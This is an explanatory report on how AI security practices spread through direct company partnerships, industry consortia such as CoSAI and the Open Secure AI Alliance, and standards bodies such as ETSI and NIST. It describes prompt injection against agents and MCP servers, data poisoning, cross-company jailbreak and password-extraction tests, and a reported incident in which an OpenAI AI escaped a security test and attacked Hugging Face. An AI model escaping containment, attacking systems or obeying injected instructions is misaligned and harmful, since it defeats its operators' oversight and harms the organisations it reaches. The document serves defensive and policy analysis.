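# Company Collaboration and Formal Standards Bodies as Sources of AI Security Practice

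## What AI security practice is and how it spreads between organisations

AI security is the protection of AI models, their data and the systems around them from theft, tampering and misuse of access. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), European standard EN 304 223, treats it as a branch of cybersecurity, and most of its tools come from there. Some of its problems are new because, unlike ordinary software, AI models can learn from data written by strangers and follow instructions in the documents they open. Companies that build or use AI have had to work out how to handle such problems while the technology kept changing. They learn from private exchanges with one another, from industry groups, and from standards published by bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). People in the field disagree about which of these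 sources is most useful to companies and in what order companies should use them.

A security practice is a repeatable way of preventing, finding or handling a security problem. For example, a developer might record the web address and date of every page in a training set, so that if somebody reports a malicious page, the developer can check whether its model was trained on it. A practice becomes a norm once organisations in a field expect it of one another, even if nobody has written it down.

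### What has to be secured

Model weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The most obvious threat is an employee who steals them. A US court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets, including chip designs and training software, for China's benefit. An insider with access to weights could take those as well. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda drawn up with more than 20 experts, cites the case and warns that one such insider could steal years of research in minutes.

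In data poisoning, an attacker plants malicious material where a developer will collect it as training data, and the finished model then behaves in ways the attacker wanted. ETSI notes that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, which is why, in its standard, it asks for the record of addresses and dates.

People with ordinary access can attack a model that is already in use. Someone may query it repeatedly until its answers reveal private information from its training data, which ETSI calls model inversion. ETSI's standard requires developers who give outside customers access to a model to control attacks made through that access, for instance by limiting how fast a customer can send queries.

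Agents are AI systems that take actions, such as sending email, running code or changing files, using tools that their owners have connected. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) gives the standard example of what can go wrong, in which a poisoned document or web page leads the agent to misuse a legitimate tool, such as an email account, to send private data to an outsider. This is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker doesn't have to break into anything, because the email tool works as its makers intended and the agent has permission to use it.

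### Three channels

In a direct partnership, two or a few named companies exchange security knowledge or access under their own terms. A consortium is a group of organisations that sets its own membership and rules and publishes shared guidance or specifications. A formal standards body is an organisation that publishes standards through recognised consensus procedures. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by Roberts and Ziosi, uses this narrow definition and notes that some scholars use a wider one that includes the rules of consortia and open-source communities.

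| Channel | Who may join | Who decides | What it publishes | Who can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct partnership | Companies that the partners choose | The partners, by agreement | Often nothing, sometimes a summary | The partners, through their contract |
| Consortium | Whoever meets the group's own terms | Members, or a board that often consists of paying sponsors | Guidance, code, technical specifications | The group, over its own members, if its rules allow |
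| Formal standards body | National standards organisations (ISO and IEC) or other members, who send experts | Delegates, by consensus and formal vote; at ISO and IEC each country has one vote | Standards, and technical specifications that have had less review | Nobody directly; laws, contracts and certification schemes can give a standard force |

None of the three channels can compel an outsider on its own. Formal standards bodies have an advantage here only because governments and large customers are used to citing their documents in statutes and purchasing contracts, which can make a voluntary text binding.

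Some organisations fit more than one row. OASIS is a standards organisation that also hosts projects much like consortia. One of these is the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), in which companies share ways of deploying AI securely. Under OASIS's *Open Project Rules* (2022), anyone may contribute to such a project, including non-members. Each dues-paying sponsor may appoint one voting member to the governing board, and contributors get a small number of expert seats. A project's draft can become a formal standard in stages. The project can stop at an ordinary release or go on to a project specification, which requires a special majority of the board. Once the board has three statements of use for the specification, it can put it forward as a full OASIS Standard. OASIS also allows for later recognition by an international standards body.

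The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) combines the open comment period of a formal standards body with the outside expertise of a consortium, but it is a government agency and decides on its guidance itself, without a vote among countries or companies. For example, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), which NIST released as a draft on 9 November 2026, classifies attacks on AI systems and the defences against them. Hamin wrote it with co-authors from NIST, a university, a company and Britain's AI Security Institute. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on agents, invites comments until 18 December, and intends the vocabulary to inform other standards.

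### One imagined finding, three routes

Engineers at Alder, a hypothetical company that builds AI agents, find a new way to slip hostile instructions to an agent. Alder fixes its own product by limiting what its agents may do after reading outside material, and it adds a test for the new method to the checks it runs before each release. Other companies' agents have the same weakness.

Alder has a direct partnership with Birch, which makes a similar product. Alder's security team calls Birch's under a confidentiality clause and hands over the working example. Birch's engineers try it, see which permissions it exploits, and tighten them, perhaps within days. Because the call is confidential, the two teams can discuss every detail, but no third company learns anything. According to Gekker and colleagues, an attack that one organisation discovers often stays unknown to others until it recurs,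 and frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have few norms or channels for sharing security knowledge with each other. They regard the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, as a partial remedy. Their view rests largely on professional experience, and some of them work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to frontier developers and could profit from the changes they propose.

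Suppose instead that Alder takes the finding to a consortium that works under the OASIS rules. All project discussion there must be public, so Alder cannot post the working attack without giving it to people who might use it. Alder therefore describes the defence in general terms. One of its engineers signs a licence agreement and submits the text, the project's editors revise it, and the board gives contributors at least 14 days' notice before it votes on an official release. Cedar, a small firm with no contacts at Alder, downloads the release without needing anyone's permission and changes how its agents handle outside material. But Cedar receives less than Birch did, because Alder kept the working attack, which would have shown Cedar whether its own product was vulnerable.

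On the formal route, an Alder employee who sits on a standards committee proposes a new requirement. The other delegates are unlikely to accept wording that fits only one attack, because the attack may be out of date before they vote. They settle on a broader requirement about what agents may do with material from outside. ETSI's standard already contains a rule of this kind, which says that an AI system should have only the permissions on other systems that its function requires.

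The text of that standard builds on a British code of practice that went through consultation in 2024. ETSI published the text as a technical specification in April 2025, put it through a three-month approval procedure from September, and published it as a European Standard in December. National bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it.

In the imagined case, a bank eventually makes the new standard a condition of purchase. Cedar had no interest in the subject until the bank raised it, but it wants the bank's business, so it restricts its agents as the standard requires, possibly without ever hearing of Alder's discovery.

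A formal standard can also help spread a finding by requiring organisations to share information. ETSI's standard requires developers to tell the organisations that run their systems about threats the developers cannot resolve, and those organisations must then tell their users. Developers and the organisations running their systems must also each publish a policy for receiving vulnerability reports. If Alder and Cedar both followed these rules, an outsider who found the same weakness would at least know where to report it.

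### Compatibility standards and protective standards

Compatibility standards spread almost unaided. For example, a railway company that lays track of the same gauge as its neighbour can run trains onto the neighbour's line as soon as the tracks connect. Roberts and Ziosi, who interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, observe that industry needs little encouragement to develop such standards, because a shared interface opens markets and saves trouble for each company that uses it.

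A company that follows a protective standard guards against harm that would partly have fallen on others. For example, an internet network that filters out traffic with forged sender addresses pays for the filtering, but the attacks it prevents would mostly have struck other networks, so each operator would like the others to filter. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that standards against such spillovers typically need a push from regulation, reputation or commerce.

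The two kinds of standard have spread at different speeds in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between language models and outside services. MCP appeared in November 2024, and by the summer of 2026 more than 21,000 server instances were detectable on the public internet, according to *Exposed by Design* (2026). Security measures spread much more slowly, and 91.8% of the 414 servers the study actively tested lacked OAuth, a widely used method of controlling who may use a service. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) examined 7,973 live servers and found that 40.55% offered their tools with no authentication. It also tested 119 servers that did use OAuth and found at least one flaw in how each of them used it.

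The two percentages measure different things, since a server without OAuth may check its callers in some other way. Not every open server is a security failure, because one that provides public information has little to protect. Many were also short-lived, with 41.6% of the confirmed servers in *Exposed by Design* gone within three days. The same study also found 687 tool instances that let a caller run commands on the server's machine without access controls, which is harder to excuse. Developers adopted the protocol quickly because it was immediately useful, but securing it took extra work.

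Security measures differ in how much they benefit people outside the organisation that adopts them. A frontier developer that guards its weights protects an asset worth billions, so it will invest in some security out of self-interest. It may still invest less than the public would want, because theft by a foreign state could do damage well beyond the company's own loss. This is why Gekker and colleagues want governments to share the cost of measures that mainly serve national security.

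The distinction also limits what one can infer from the history of the internet, where the Internet Engineering Task Force, a newer and more agile body, prevailed over ISO in setting standards. Roberts and Ziosi see some merit in the argument that industry groups will likewise displace the formal bodies in AI, but they resist it because the internet's standards were compatibility standards, which companies had every reason to make work. Companies have less reason to make protective standards work, so the formal bodies' links to regulators and certifiers may matter more than their slowness.

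### Four levels of adoption

Adoption is the uptake of a norm, but the word covers four very different levels. Awareness means that somebody at Cedar knows the guidance on agents exists. Reference means that Cedar cites the guidance in its policies or sales material. Implementation means that Cedar's agents actually run with narrower permissions. Verified compliance means that an outside assessor has checked that they do.

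A survey for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) shows that even the lower levels can be far apart. Between November 2025 and January 2026, consultants working on DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) asked 50 firms that sell AI security services about the government's voluntary AI Security Code of Practice and the ETSI standard that grew out of it.

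| What the firms reported | Code of practice | ETSI standard |
|---|---|---|
| Aware of the document | 92% | 86% |
| Refer to it when creating or selling services | 50% | 48% |
| Refer to it when dealing with clients | 16% | 14% |

All three rows describe awareness or reference, and none shows that any AI system became more secure. The respondents were security specialists, so the figures are likely to be lower among companies that only build or use AI. The sample is also so small that a single firm changes a percentage by two points.

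Publishing a document makes adoption possible but does not ensure it. A company has to hear of the document, judge that it applies, find people who can carry it out, and pay them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Aligning AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the draft British code had broad support in public consultation, but that many organisations already using AI were unaware of AI-specific risks or lacked technical capacity. Respondents could support the code without committing to implement it. In DSIT's survey, 70% of AI security firms said greater client demand would lead them to offer more services, and 51% said legislation would. This fits the view that protective norms need outside pressure.

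Outsiders can rarely observe the upper two levels. Roberts and Ziosi found no public dataset of who adopts which standards, which is one reason they relied on interviews. Even solid evidence of implementation would not show what caused it. Many of the providers who expected the British codes to have a strong influence told DSIT's researchers that the codes reinforced what their services already did. Such a company would count as an adopter at every level without having changed anything.

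## The case for direct partnerships between companies

Two companies that work together directly can change their defences without waiting for anyone else to agree. This matters most in fields like agent security, where methods go out of date within months. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, calls the field nascent and prompt injection an unsolved weakness of language models. A standards committee therefore has little settled practice to write down, and engineers who are still experimenting have much of the useful knowledge.

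Much of the evidence about what companies want comes from a US government enquiry. NIST published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) in January, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) took comments until 9 March. Cybersecurity Dive reported more than 930 comments. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review for the Technology Policy Institute, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) counted more than 80 substantive comments and listed ten common positions. The most common was that NIST should extend its existing security guidance to agents instead of building a new framework. Private partnerships are not on the list, so the case for them has to draw on reasons that companies and trade groups gave for other purposes, mostly to argue against early regulation.

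### Reasons for working directly

The most familiar argument for direct partnerships is speed. In *AI Cybersecurity Can’t Wait for Washington*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Tews (2026) argues that AI models now find software flaws too quickly for the old routine of discovering, disclosing and patching them. She says threats change in hours, while regulators work in cycles of consultation. She wants companies to act first and government to codify what they learn: "Standards should follow, not precede, practice." Hersey (2025), in *Don’t expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*, reports a similar concern from Oliver Ilott, director of Britain's AI Security Institute. Ilott warned that the pace of development would make standards hard to devise, because developers were already looking ahead to riskier systems.

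An older study gives this argument partial support. *Towards Secure AI* (2024), from CETaS, a security research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, found that international standards for protecting AI systems from attack were at an early stage, while threats to AI supply chains and threats introduced by generative AI were changing rapidly. But it also found that many of the problems were not new and that updated cybersecurity standards could deal with them. CETaS recommended more government support for standards bodies, and future standards that offer specific defences as well as identify vulnerabilities. It agreed that formal standards were behind on the newest threats, but did not conclude that companies should turn to one another. The gap has also narrowed since March 2024, because ETSI published its AI security standard in December 2025.

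Another reason is that few organisations have the necessary expertise. The Frontier Model Forum reports that many frontier developers are already working on new defences against prompt injection, including new ways to design agents and train the underlying models. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology and communications firms, told NIST that nobody can write meaningful best practices without consulting the people who design and run these systems.

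Some of the work also requires access that only a developer can give, such as to an unreleased model or a released one with its filters relaxed. Developers also give such access to organizations that are not companies. OpenAI worked with CAISI in July 2025 to find and fix security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that acts on a user's behalf. Ilott said that developers submitted models to his institute before release, though no law required it, because they wanted to know about any dangers.

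Some details are too sensitive to publish. CCIA wants developers to give the businesses that build on their models clear documentation of each model's safety boundaries, but it warns that mandatory public disclosure could show attackers how to attack the models. A private arrangement like the imagined call from Alder to Birch avoids this problem.

Joint work can also pass on knowledge that documents leave out. A written rule about an agent's permissions rarely records the failed attempts behind it, and an engineer who watches an attack succeed learns things that the rule's author never thought to mention. TechNet (2026), a lobby group of technology executives, told NIST that developers are discovering many of the best safeguards for agents through deployment, real-world testing and red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). However, TechNet was asking for room to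 experiment and did not compare partnerships with other ways of learning.

The last reason is the risk of locking in a poor method too early. TechNet warned that premature mandates could freeze security approaches "before the field has identified best-in-class techniques". The worry is reasonable because defences against prompt injection have a bad record so far. Two of the filings that Wallsten and Oh Lam reviewed cite evidence that attackers who adapted to such defences got past them more than 90% of the time.

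Wallsten and Oh Lam describe how a bad choice by NIST could persist. Many commenters want each agent to carry a verifiable identity, and several are promoting their own designs. If NIST picked one of these designs, other firms would have to build around it. Courts might treat the choice as the measure of reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers might require it, even if NIST called it voluntary.

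TechNet asked NIST to build on the agent security principles of CoSAI, the coalition hosted by OASIS, and to support open, consensus-based standards for identifying agents, so it should not be read as an advocate of private deals. It objects to rules that prescribe a particular design and prefers guidelines that define the result and leave the method to the developer. The American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute asked for voluntary, technology-neutral guidance, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Frontier Model Forum wants public guidance on agents' access to tools and better ways to test them.

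Commenters saw roles for government that included implementation guidance, information-sharing and the promotion of standards, according to NIST's own account of the comments, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). NIST had asked how government could help, so companies had little reason to discuss what they do privately. The comments are still evidence against early mandates, but they do not directly support partnerships over other channels.

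### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, two rival frontier developers, each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public API, so it did not need the model weights. Each company relaxed some safeguards around its own models that would have blocked the tests. OpenAI compared the Claude results with those of four of its own models, and both companies published their findings in August.

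Most of the tests concerned alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), but some dealt with security. In one, testers put a password in a model's hidden instructions, told the model to keep it secret, and tried to trick the model into revealing it. Both Claude models and OpenAI's o3 had perfect scores. On a harder version with a secret phrase, the Claude models did as well as o3 and o4-mini or slightly better. They did worse than those two models against jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's trained refusals. The transcripts also contained failures that can't be seen from a score alone. In one, Opus 4 identified the trick, stated that it should output nothing, and printed the password while explaining why.

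OpenAI reported that the exercise let it see its models in new scenarios and led it to re-examine some of its own tests. This is the best evidence, though modest, that companies learn from working together directly. Most of the lessons OpenAI listed confirmed research priorities it already had, and it credited the improvements in its next model, GPT-5, largely to its own training methods. The exercise shows that rivals can give each other unusual access and publish the results within a few months. It is much weaker evidence that either company's products became more secure as a result. OpenAI also concluded that more standardisation would make future rounds easier, and named the American and British government institutes as especially useful for this.

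Techzine (2025) reports that Anthropic soon revoked the access after a dispute over its terms of use, although both companies said the dispute was unrelated to the tests.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's second arrangement was much larger. It aimed to secure ordinary software with the help of an AI model, so it is evidence about partnerships as a channel for security practice but not about how to protect AI systems.

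Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) sets out the terms of the partnership as they stood on 7 April. Anthropic gave 11 named partners, among them Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay for the model. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The partners were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, and to share information and good practice with each other as far as they could. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

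At first, the partners' agreements limited what they could tell outsiders. Anthropic said partners had asked for confidentiality because they worried about sharing sensitive findings and becoming targets (Babu, 2026, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*). A leaked finding could quickly have become an attack, since Mythos produced a working exploit on the first attempt more than 83% of the time in Anthropic's tests (Quartz, 2026).

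In mid-May, Anthropic began telling partners that they could disclose their involvement and share findings, tools, code and good practice at their own discretion. They could now share these with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the media or the public. Partners still had to follow responsible disclosure, the custom of giving a software's maintainers time to fix a flaw before publishing it. Tech Brew puts the usual period at 90 days.

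By early June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 further organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, each of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Many partners had also begun using the model to write patches and to check new software before release. Verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck, rather than finding them. On 6 October, Anthropic announced that existing members would move to one tier of an expanded programme to which security professionals can apply.

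Glasswing resembled a large set of separate partnerships with Anthropic, which supplied the model, chose who got it and wrote the terms. That control meant it was not a consortium, but with about 200 organisations it had also grown too large to be a direct partnership in the usual sense.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to private arrangements is that outsiders learn of the findings late or never. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* describes critics' complaint that a few dozen organisations saw what Mythos could find before everyone else did, an advantage that the looser sharing rules did not remove. On 18 May, US Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks. Anthropic had begun telling partners about the new rules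 the week before, so his letter can't have caused the change, though Quartz reports wider pressure from lawmakers and others.

Defenders of the arrangement can answer that its benefits reached many outsiders. According to Quartz, banks with access shared findings with community and regional banks that had none. Mythos also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used to run firewalls, and the maintainers patched it. That update makes anyone who installs it safer, including people outside Glasswing.

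This reply is weaker for AI systems, where the objection mostly still holds. OpenBSD's maintainers can fix a flaw for everyone, but when agents from dozens of companies share a weakness, each company has to change its own product. Alder's call to Birch did not help Cedar. The May rules would not have guaranteed Cedar a warning either, since they allowed partners to share findings but did not require it.

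Critics can also object that the stronger partner sets the terms. Anthropic decided who could use Mythos, on what security conditions and at what price. Even a company of similar size can lose its access, as OpenAI did in 2025. But partners have some bargaining power. Glasswing's members asked for confidentiality and got it, and Tech Brew reports that OpenAI and the French developer Mistral were offering rival models to large organisations, so at least some customers had an alternative.

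Others want to rely less on a single supplier. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) proposes a standardised framework for deciding who gets advanced AI cyber capabilities. Anthropic itself suggested in April that an independent body with public and private members might be the ideal home for such work in the medium term, but the October programme is still its own.

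Outsiders also have trouble checking the results. OpenAI warned readers against sweeping conclusions from its tests of Claude, partly because it knew its own models much better. It had also developed some of the prompts by attacking its own models, so they could miss weaknesses specific to Claude. Both companies published their results, so readers could at least compare accounts from two firms with opposing interests.

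Glasswing's findings were harder to check because Anthropic could not publish flaws that nobody had yet fixed. For many of these, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a description of the flaw. The hash doesn't reveal the description, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had the same text in April. The hash doesn't show whether the flaw was serious, which the software's maintainers are better placed to judge. Readers can check the patched examples now but have to wait to check most of the rest.

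### Where a small consortium would do as well

The risk of committing to a poor method too early is a reason to avoid binding rules and to specify results instead of designs. A consortium can do both, so this risk does not favour partnerships over consortia. Private deals can make the problem worse. TechNet fears that agent identification could come to depend on proprietary registries, licence fees and tokens tied to one platform, and two dominant companies could cause this by agreement without involving a standards body.

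Scarce expertise is, if anything, a reason to prefer a consortium, because if only ten companies understand a problem, all ten together will know more than any two of them. Companies in a consortium may hesitate to talk for fear of breaking competition law, but two rivals face the same difficulty. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) wants a legal safe harbour for such work.

At the start, no group can act faster than a partnership, because Alder can call Birch the same afternoon. That advantage shrinks after the first few days if a consortium lets its members' engineers exchange warnings without a board vote. Tews's example doesn't prove that pairs are faster. Anthropic changed Glasswing's disclosure rules about five weeks after launch, when around 50 organisations were taking part, and it could do so because one company controlled the terms. Tews compares this with a federal agency,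 so her example is little evidence of how a well-run consortium would have performed.

Sensitive details call for a small, trusted group, though it may have more than two members. Each extra recipient could leak a working attack, but Glasswing's confidentiality terms covered dozens of organisations. A closed consortium could adopt similar terms, but an OASIS project could not because its discussions are public.

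Joint work and special access to models are the best reasons for a direct partnership. Two teams can work through an attack together in a way that a committee of 30 can't, although a consortium could still bring the teams together and circulate what they learn. Access is harder to delegate to a consortium because only the developer can decide to relax its safeguards for a particular recipient or hand over an unreleased model, and it will want the power to withdraw that access if something goes wrong. A consortium could draft a standard contract for such access, which would save time and might protect the weaker party, but the developer would still have to sign it.

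## The case for open industry consortia

An open consortium routinely publishes its work, whereas a direct partnership helps outsiders only when the partners decide to publish. A small company like Cedar can therefore use what a consortium's better-informed engineers have worked out. Supporters say this openness barely slows the work, because the engineers can start drafting as soon as they agree on a topic and don't have to win over delegates from dozens of countries. In *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI*, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, also offers itself as a neutral home where rivals can collaborate on infrastructure they all depend on.

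Some practices are also of little use until many organizations adopt them. Customers can check a developer's digital signature on a model only if their software reads the format the developer used, and two companies cannot settle a format for everybody else.

### How the Coalition for Secure AI works

Google security executives Adkins and Venables (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* that the company had spent about a year assembling the coalition. CoSAI launched on 18 July 2024 with 14 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. In its charter, CoSAI (2024) said that developers were struggling with "a patchwork of guidelines and standards" that were often inconsistent.

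Six of CoSAI's founders, Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and PayPal, were "premier sponsors", according to Campus Technology's *Tech Giants Form Open Source AI Security Group* (2024). By November 2025, CoSAI had more than 40 partners and ten premier sponsors, several of which sell security products. Sponsors get seats on the governing board and representation on the technical steering committee, which oversees the technical work, according to CoSAI's *Mission and Scope*. CoSAI lists employees of Google and Cisco as co-chairs of the board, and employees of IBM and Anthropic as co-chairs of the committee. Technical participation is free, and sponsors fund the rest.

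Four workstreams do the writing. They cover the software supply chain, organisations' defences against AI-related attacks, security risk governance, and agent design. The workstream on agents came after the launch. Each workstream has a public GitHub repository.

A draft starts in a workstream, whose leads usually work for member companies. The leads for the signing guidance, for example, came from Wiz, Cohere and Microsoft. Contributors then revise the text in the repository, and OASIS requires a board vote before an official release.

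In a review of its second year, CoSAI (2026) lists six publications between September 2025 and May 2026, on subjects including incident response, agents' identities and the division of responsibility between companies that supply an AI system and those that use it. This suggests that a group with open membership can publish steadily on a changing subject, though the number of publications doesn't measure their quality.

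### Signing machine-learning artifacts

If Cedar downloaded a model from a public site, it couldn't tell by looking at the model's billions of numbers whether somebody had altered a few. CoSAI's guidance on signing addresses this problem. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) describes a three-stage approach that starts with an ordinary digital signature.

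Suppose Alder publishes a model *M*. It first computes a hash, *H(M)*, the same kind of short code that Anthropic published for unpatched flaws in Project Glasswing. Changing even one number in the model changes the hash. Alder then combines the hash with a private key, which only Alder holds, to produce a signature:

*s = Sign(private key, H(M))*

Cedar downloads some files, *M′*, together with the signature. It computes the hash of those files itself and runs a check with Alder's public key, which anyone may have:

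*Verify(public key, H(M′), s)*

The check succeeds only if Cedar has exactly the files that Alder signed. A model usually comes as many files, so Alder can list the hash of each one and sign the list. Swapping even one file then makes the check fail. Cedar still has to get the public key from a source it trusts, because an attacker who can replace both the model and the key can make a false model pass.

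The second stage links signatures into a chain. If Cedar trains Alder's model further on its own data, the model's numbers change and Alder's signature no longer matches. Cedar therefore signs the new model and includes a signed reference to the original. A hospital that buys Cedar's version can trace it back to Alder, and if Alder later discovers poisoned training data, the hospital can find out whether its model descends from the affected one.

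In the third stage, developers attach attestations, which are signed, machine-readable statements about a model. A statement might list the training data or the tests that the model passed. The hospital can then set a policy that blocks its computers from loading any model without the required statements.

| Attack | Does checking the signature stop it? |
|---|---|
| Someone alters the model on a download site | Yes, if the user has the genuine public key |
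| Someone publishes a false model under the developer's name | Yes, on the same condition |
| Someone poisons the training data before the developer signs | No, because the developer signs the poisoned model; a chain of signatures helps to find its descendants later |
| Someone steals the developer's private key | No, until the developer withdraws the key and users find out |
| Someone offers an old, vulnerable version with its genuine signature | No, unless the user also checks that the version is current |
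| Someone copies secret weights | No, because signing does not hide the files |
| Someone sends hostile instructions to a running agent | No, because the model's files stay the same |

Attestations have a similar limit. A valid one proves who made the statement, but the statement may be false.

Signing is well suited to a consortium because it is partly a compatibility standard. Developers, download sites and customers all gain from one format, and nobody has to reveal a working attack to agree on it. However, in its announcement OASIS Open treats adoption as only a matter of how fast organisations can move, and gives no figures on how many sign their models or check signatures. Checking matters as much as signing, since a signature does not protect Cedar unless Cedar verifies it. CoSAI is also preparing a maturity model for artifact integrity that organisations could use to judge their progress.

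### The Model Context Protocol

MCP began at one company, Anthropic, which wanted to save developers from writing a separate connector for every pairing of an AI application with an outside service. Connecting ten applications to 20 services could take 200 connectors, but a common protocol would reduce that to 30 pieces of software, one for each application and service.

The owner of a service runs an MCP server, which offers a list of tools and describes each in ordinary language. The AI application shows these descriptions to its model. When the model chooses a tool, the application sends the request to the server and passes the result back to the model. The model therefore reads text from the server in both the descriptions and the results, and an attacker who controls either can hide instructions there.

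Anthropic later moved MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation, so companies that had built products on the protocol no longer depended on one that a competitor controlled alone. The foundation's "platinum members" include Anthropic, Block, OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and others, according to PYMNTS's *Linux Foundation Says New Organization Brings Open Governance to Agentic AI*. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools* that the foundation took in the four tools in October.

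CoSAI published its guidance on MCP security in January 2026, 14 months after the protocol appeared. The paper sorts 40 threats into 12 categories, according to the *CoSAI* entry on ai-era.pages.dev, an unofficial wiki. CoSAI is already working on a second version.

This is mixed evidence that consortia are fast. Much of the delay may have been unavoidable, since engineers could hardly have catalogued 40 threats before anyone had used the protocol. But developers had put up thousands of servers in the meantime, and guidance does not change servers that are already running. The studies that found so many servers without authentication appeared in 2026, and *Exposed by Design* was still counting servers that summer, months after CoSAI's paper. These studies do not show that the guidance failed, because the share of unprotected servers could have been higher before it was published.

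Shared governance of MCP may improve security more than guidance can. The protocol's maintainers can change the specification and the software that developers copy when they build a server, so that new servers are safer even if their owners have never heard of CoSAI.

### OWASP's lists

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a community of security specialists best known for its short lists of common software weaknesses. It has extended this method to AI with a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025 with input from more than 100 experts. ai-era.pages.dev's *OWASP* describes the group's output as awareness frameworks and risk classifications rather than enforceable compliance standards, and credits the group with documenting new threats quickly.

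A list of ten risks is easy to read and gives engineers and buyers common names for problems. It helps most with awareness, the lowest of the four levels of adoption. An engineer at Cedar can learn from the list that agents can misuse tools, but still has to work out which permissions to remove.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The newest large consortium, the Open Secure AI Alliance, grew out of a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The company tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. OpenAI then revealed that the attacker was its own AI, which had escaped from a security test. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) describes the incident as background to the alliance, which Nvidia launched on 27 July.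 Its founders concluded that defenders need tools they can inspect and control. Hugging Face had depended on models whose safeguards other companies controlled, and it could not negotiate an exception in the middle of an attack.

The alliance grew from about two dozen members to more than 120 in a week. On 4 August, it published a proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), drafted by contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares SAFE to NASA's confidential system for reporting aviation incidents.

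Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes the draft's terms. Members would have to report certain near misses and any incident in which an AI system enters someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects something is wrong. Believing that the target was simulated would not exempt them. They would have to warn affected organisations as soon as possible, send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and report on repairs within 90 days. They would also have to keep the evidence, including prompts, tool calls and the agent's permissions.

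SAFE would look for failures that recur across these reports and turn them into advice, tests and rules for detecting attacks. For agents that reach real systems by accident, THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) lists possible recommendations, such as blocking every outgoing network connection by default and automatically stopping an agent when it is unclear what it is allowed to do.

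This design could fix a weakness of the OASIS route, where Alder could not share its working attack because all discussion was public. Under SAFE, Alder could share the attack in confidence, and Cedar could receive a test based on it. The analysts would have to write the test carefully, because a test that exposes a weakness can also show an attacker how to exploit it. SAFE would also need companies to disclose information without any formal legal protection for it.

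The alliance has delivered less than its rapid growth might suggest, though its members have contributed a good deal of software. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) lists Okta's tools for identifying agents, two security tools from Palo Alto Networks, and Microsoft's PyRIT, which helps testers look for risks in AI systems. Hugging Face contributed Safetensors, a file format for model weights. Having these in one place is useful, but members had built many of them for their own purposes, and PyRIT and Safetensors were public well before the alliance existed.

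On 2 September, Nvidia handed the Open Secure AI Alliance to the Linux Foundation. SAFE is still a proposal, so its reporting deadlines do not bind anyone yet. The home page the alliance set up after the move, *AI security has to be built in the open*, invites comments on the proposal.

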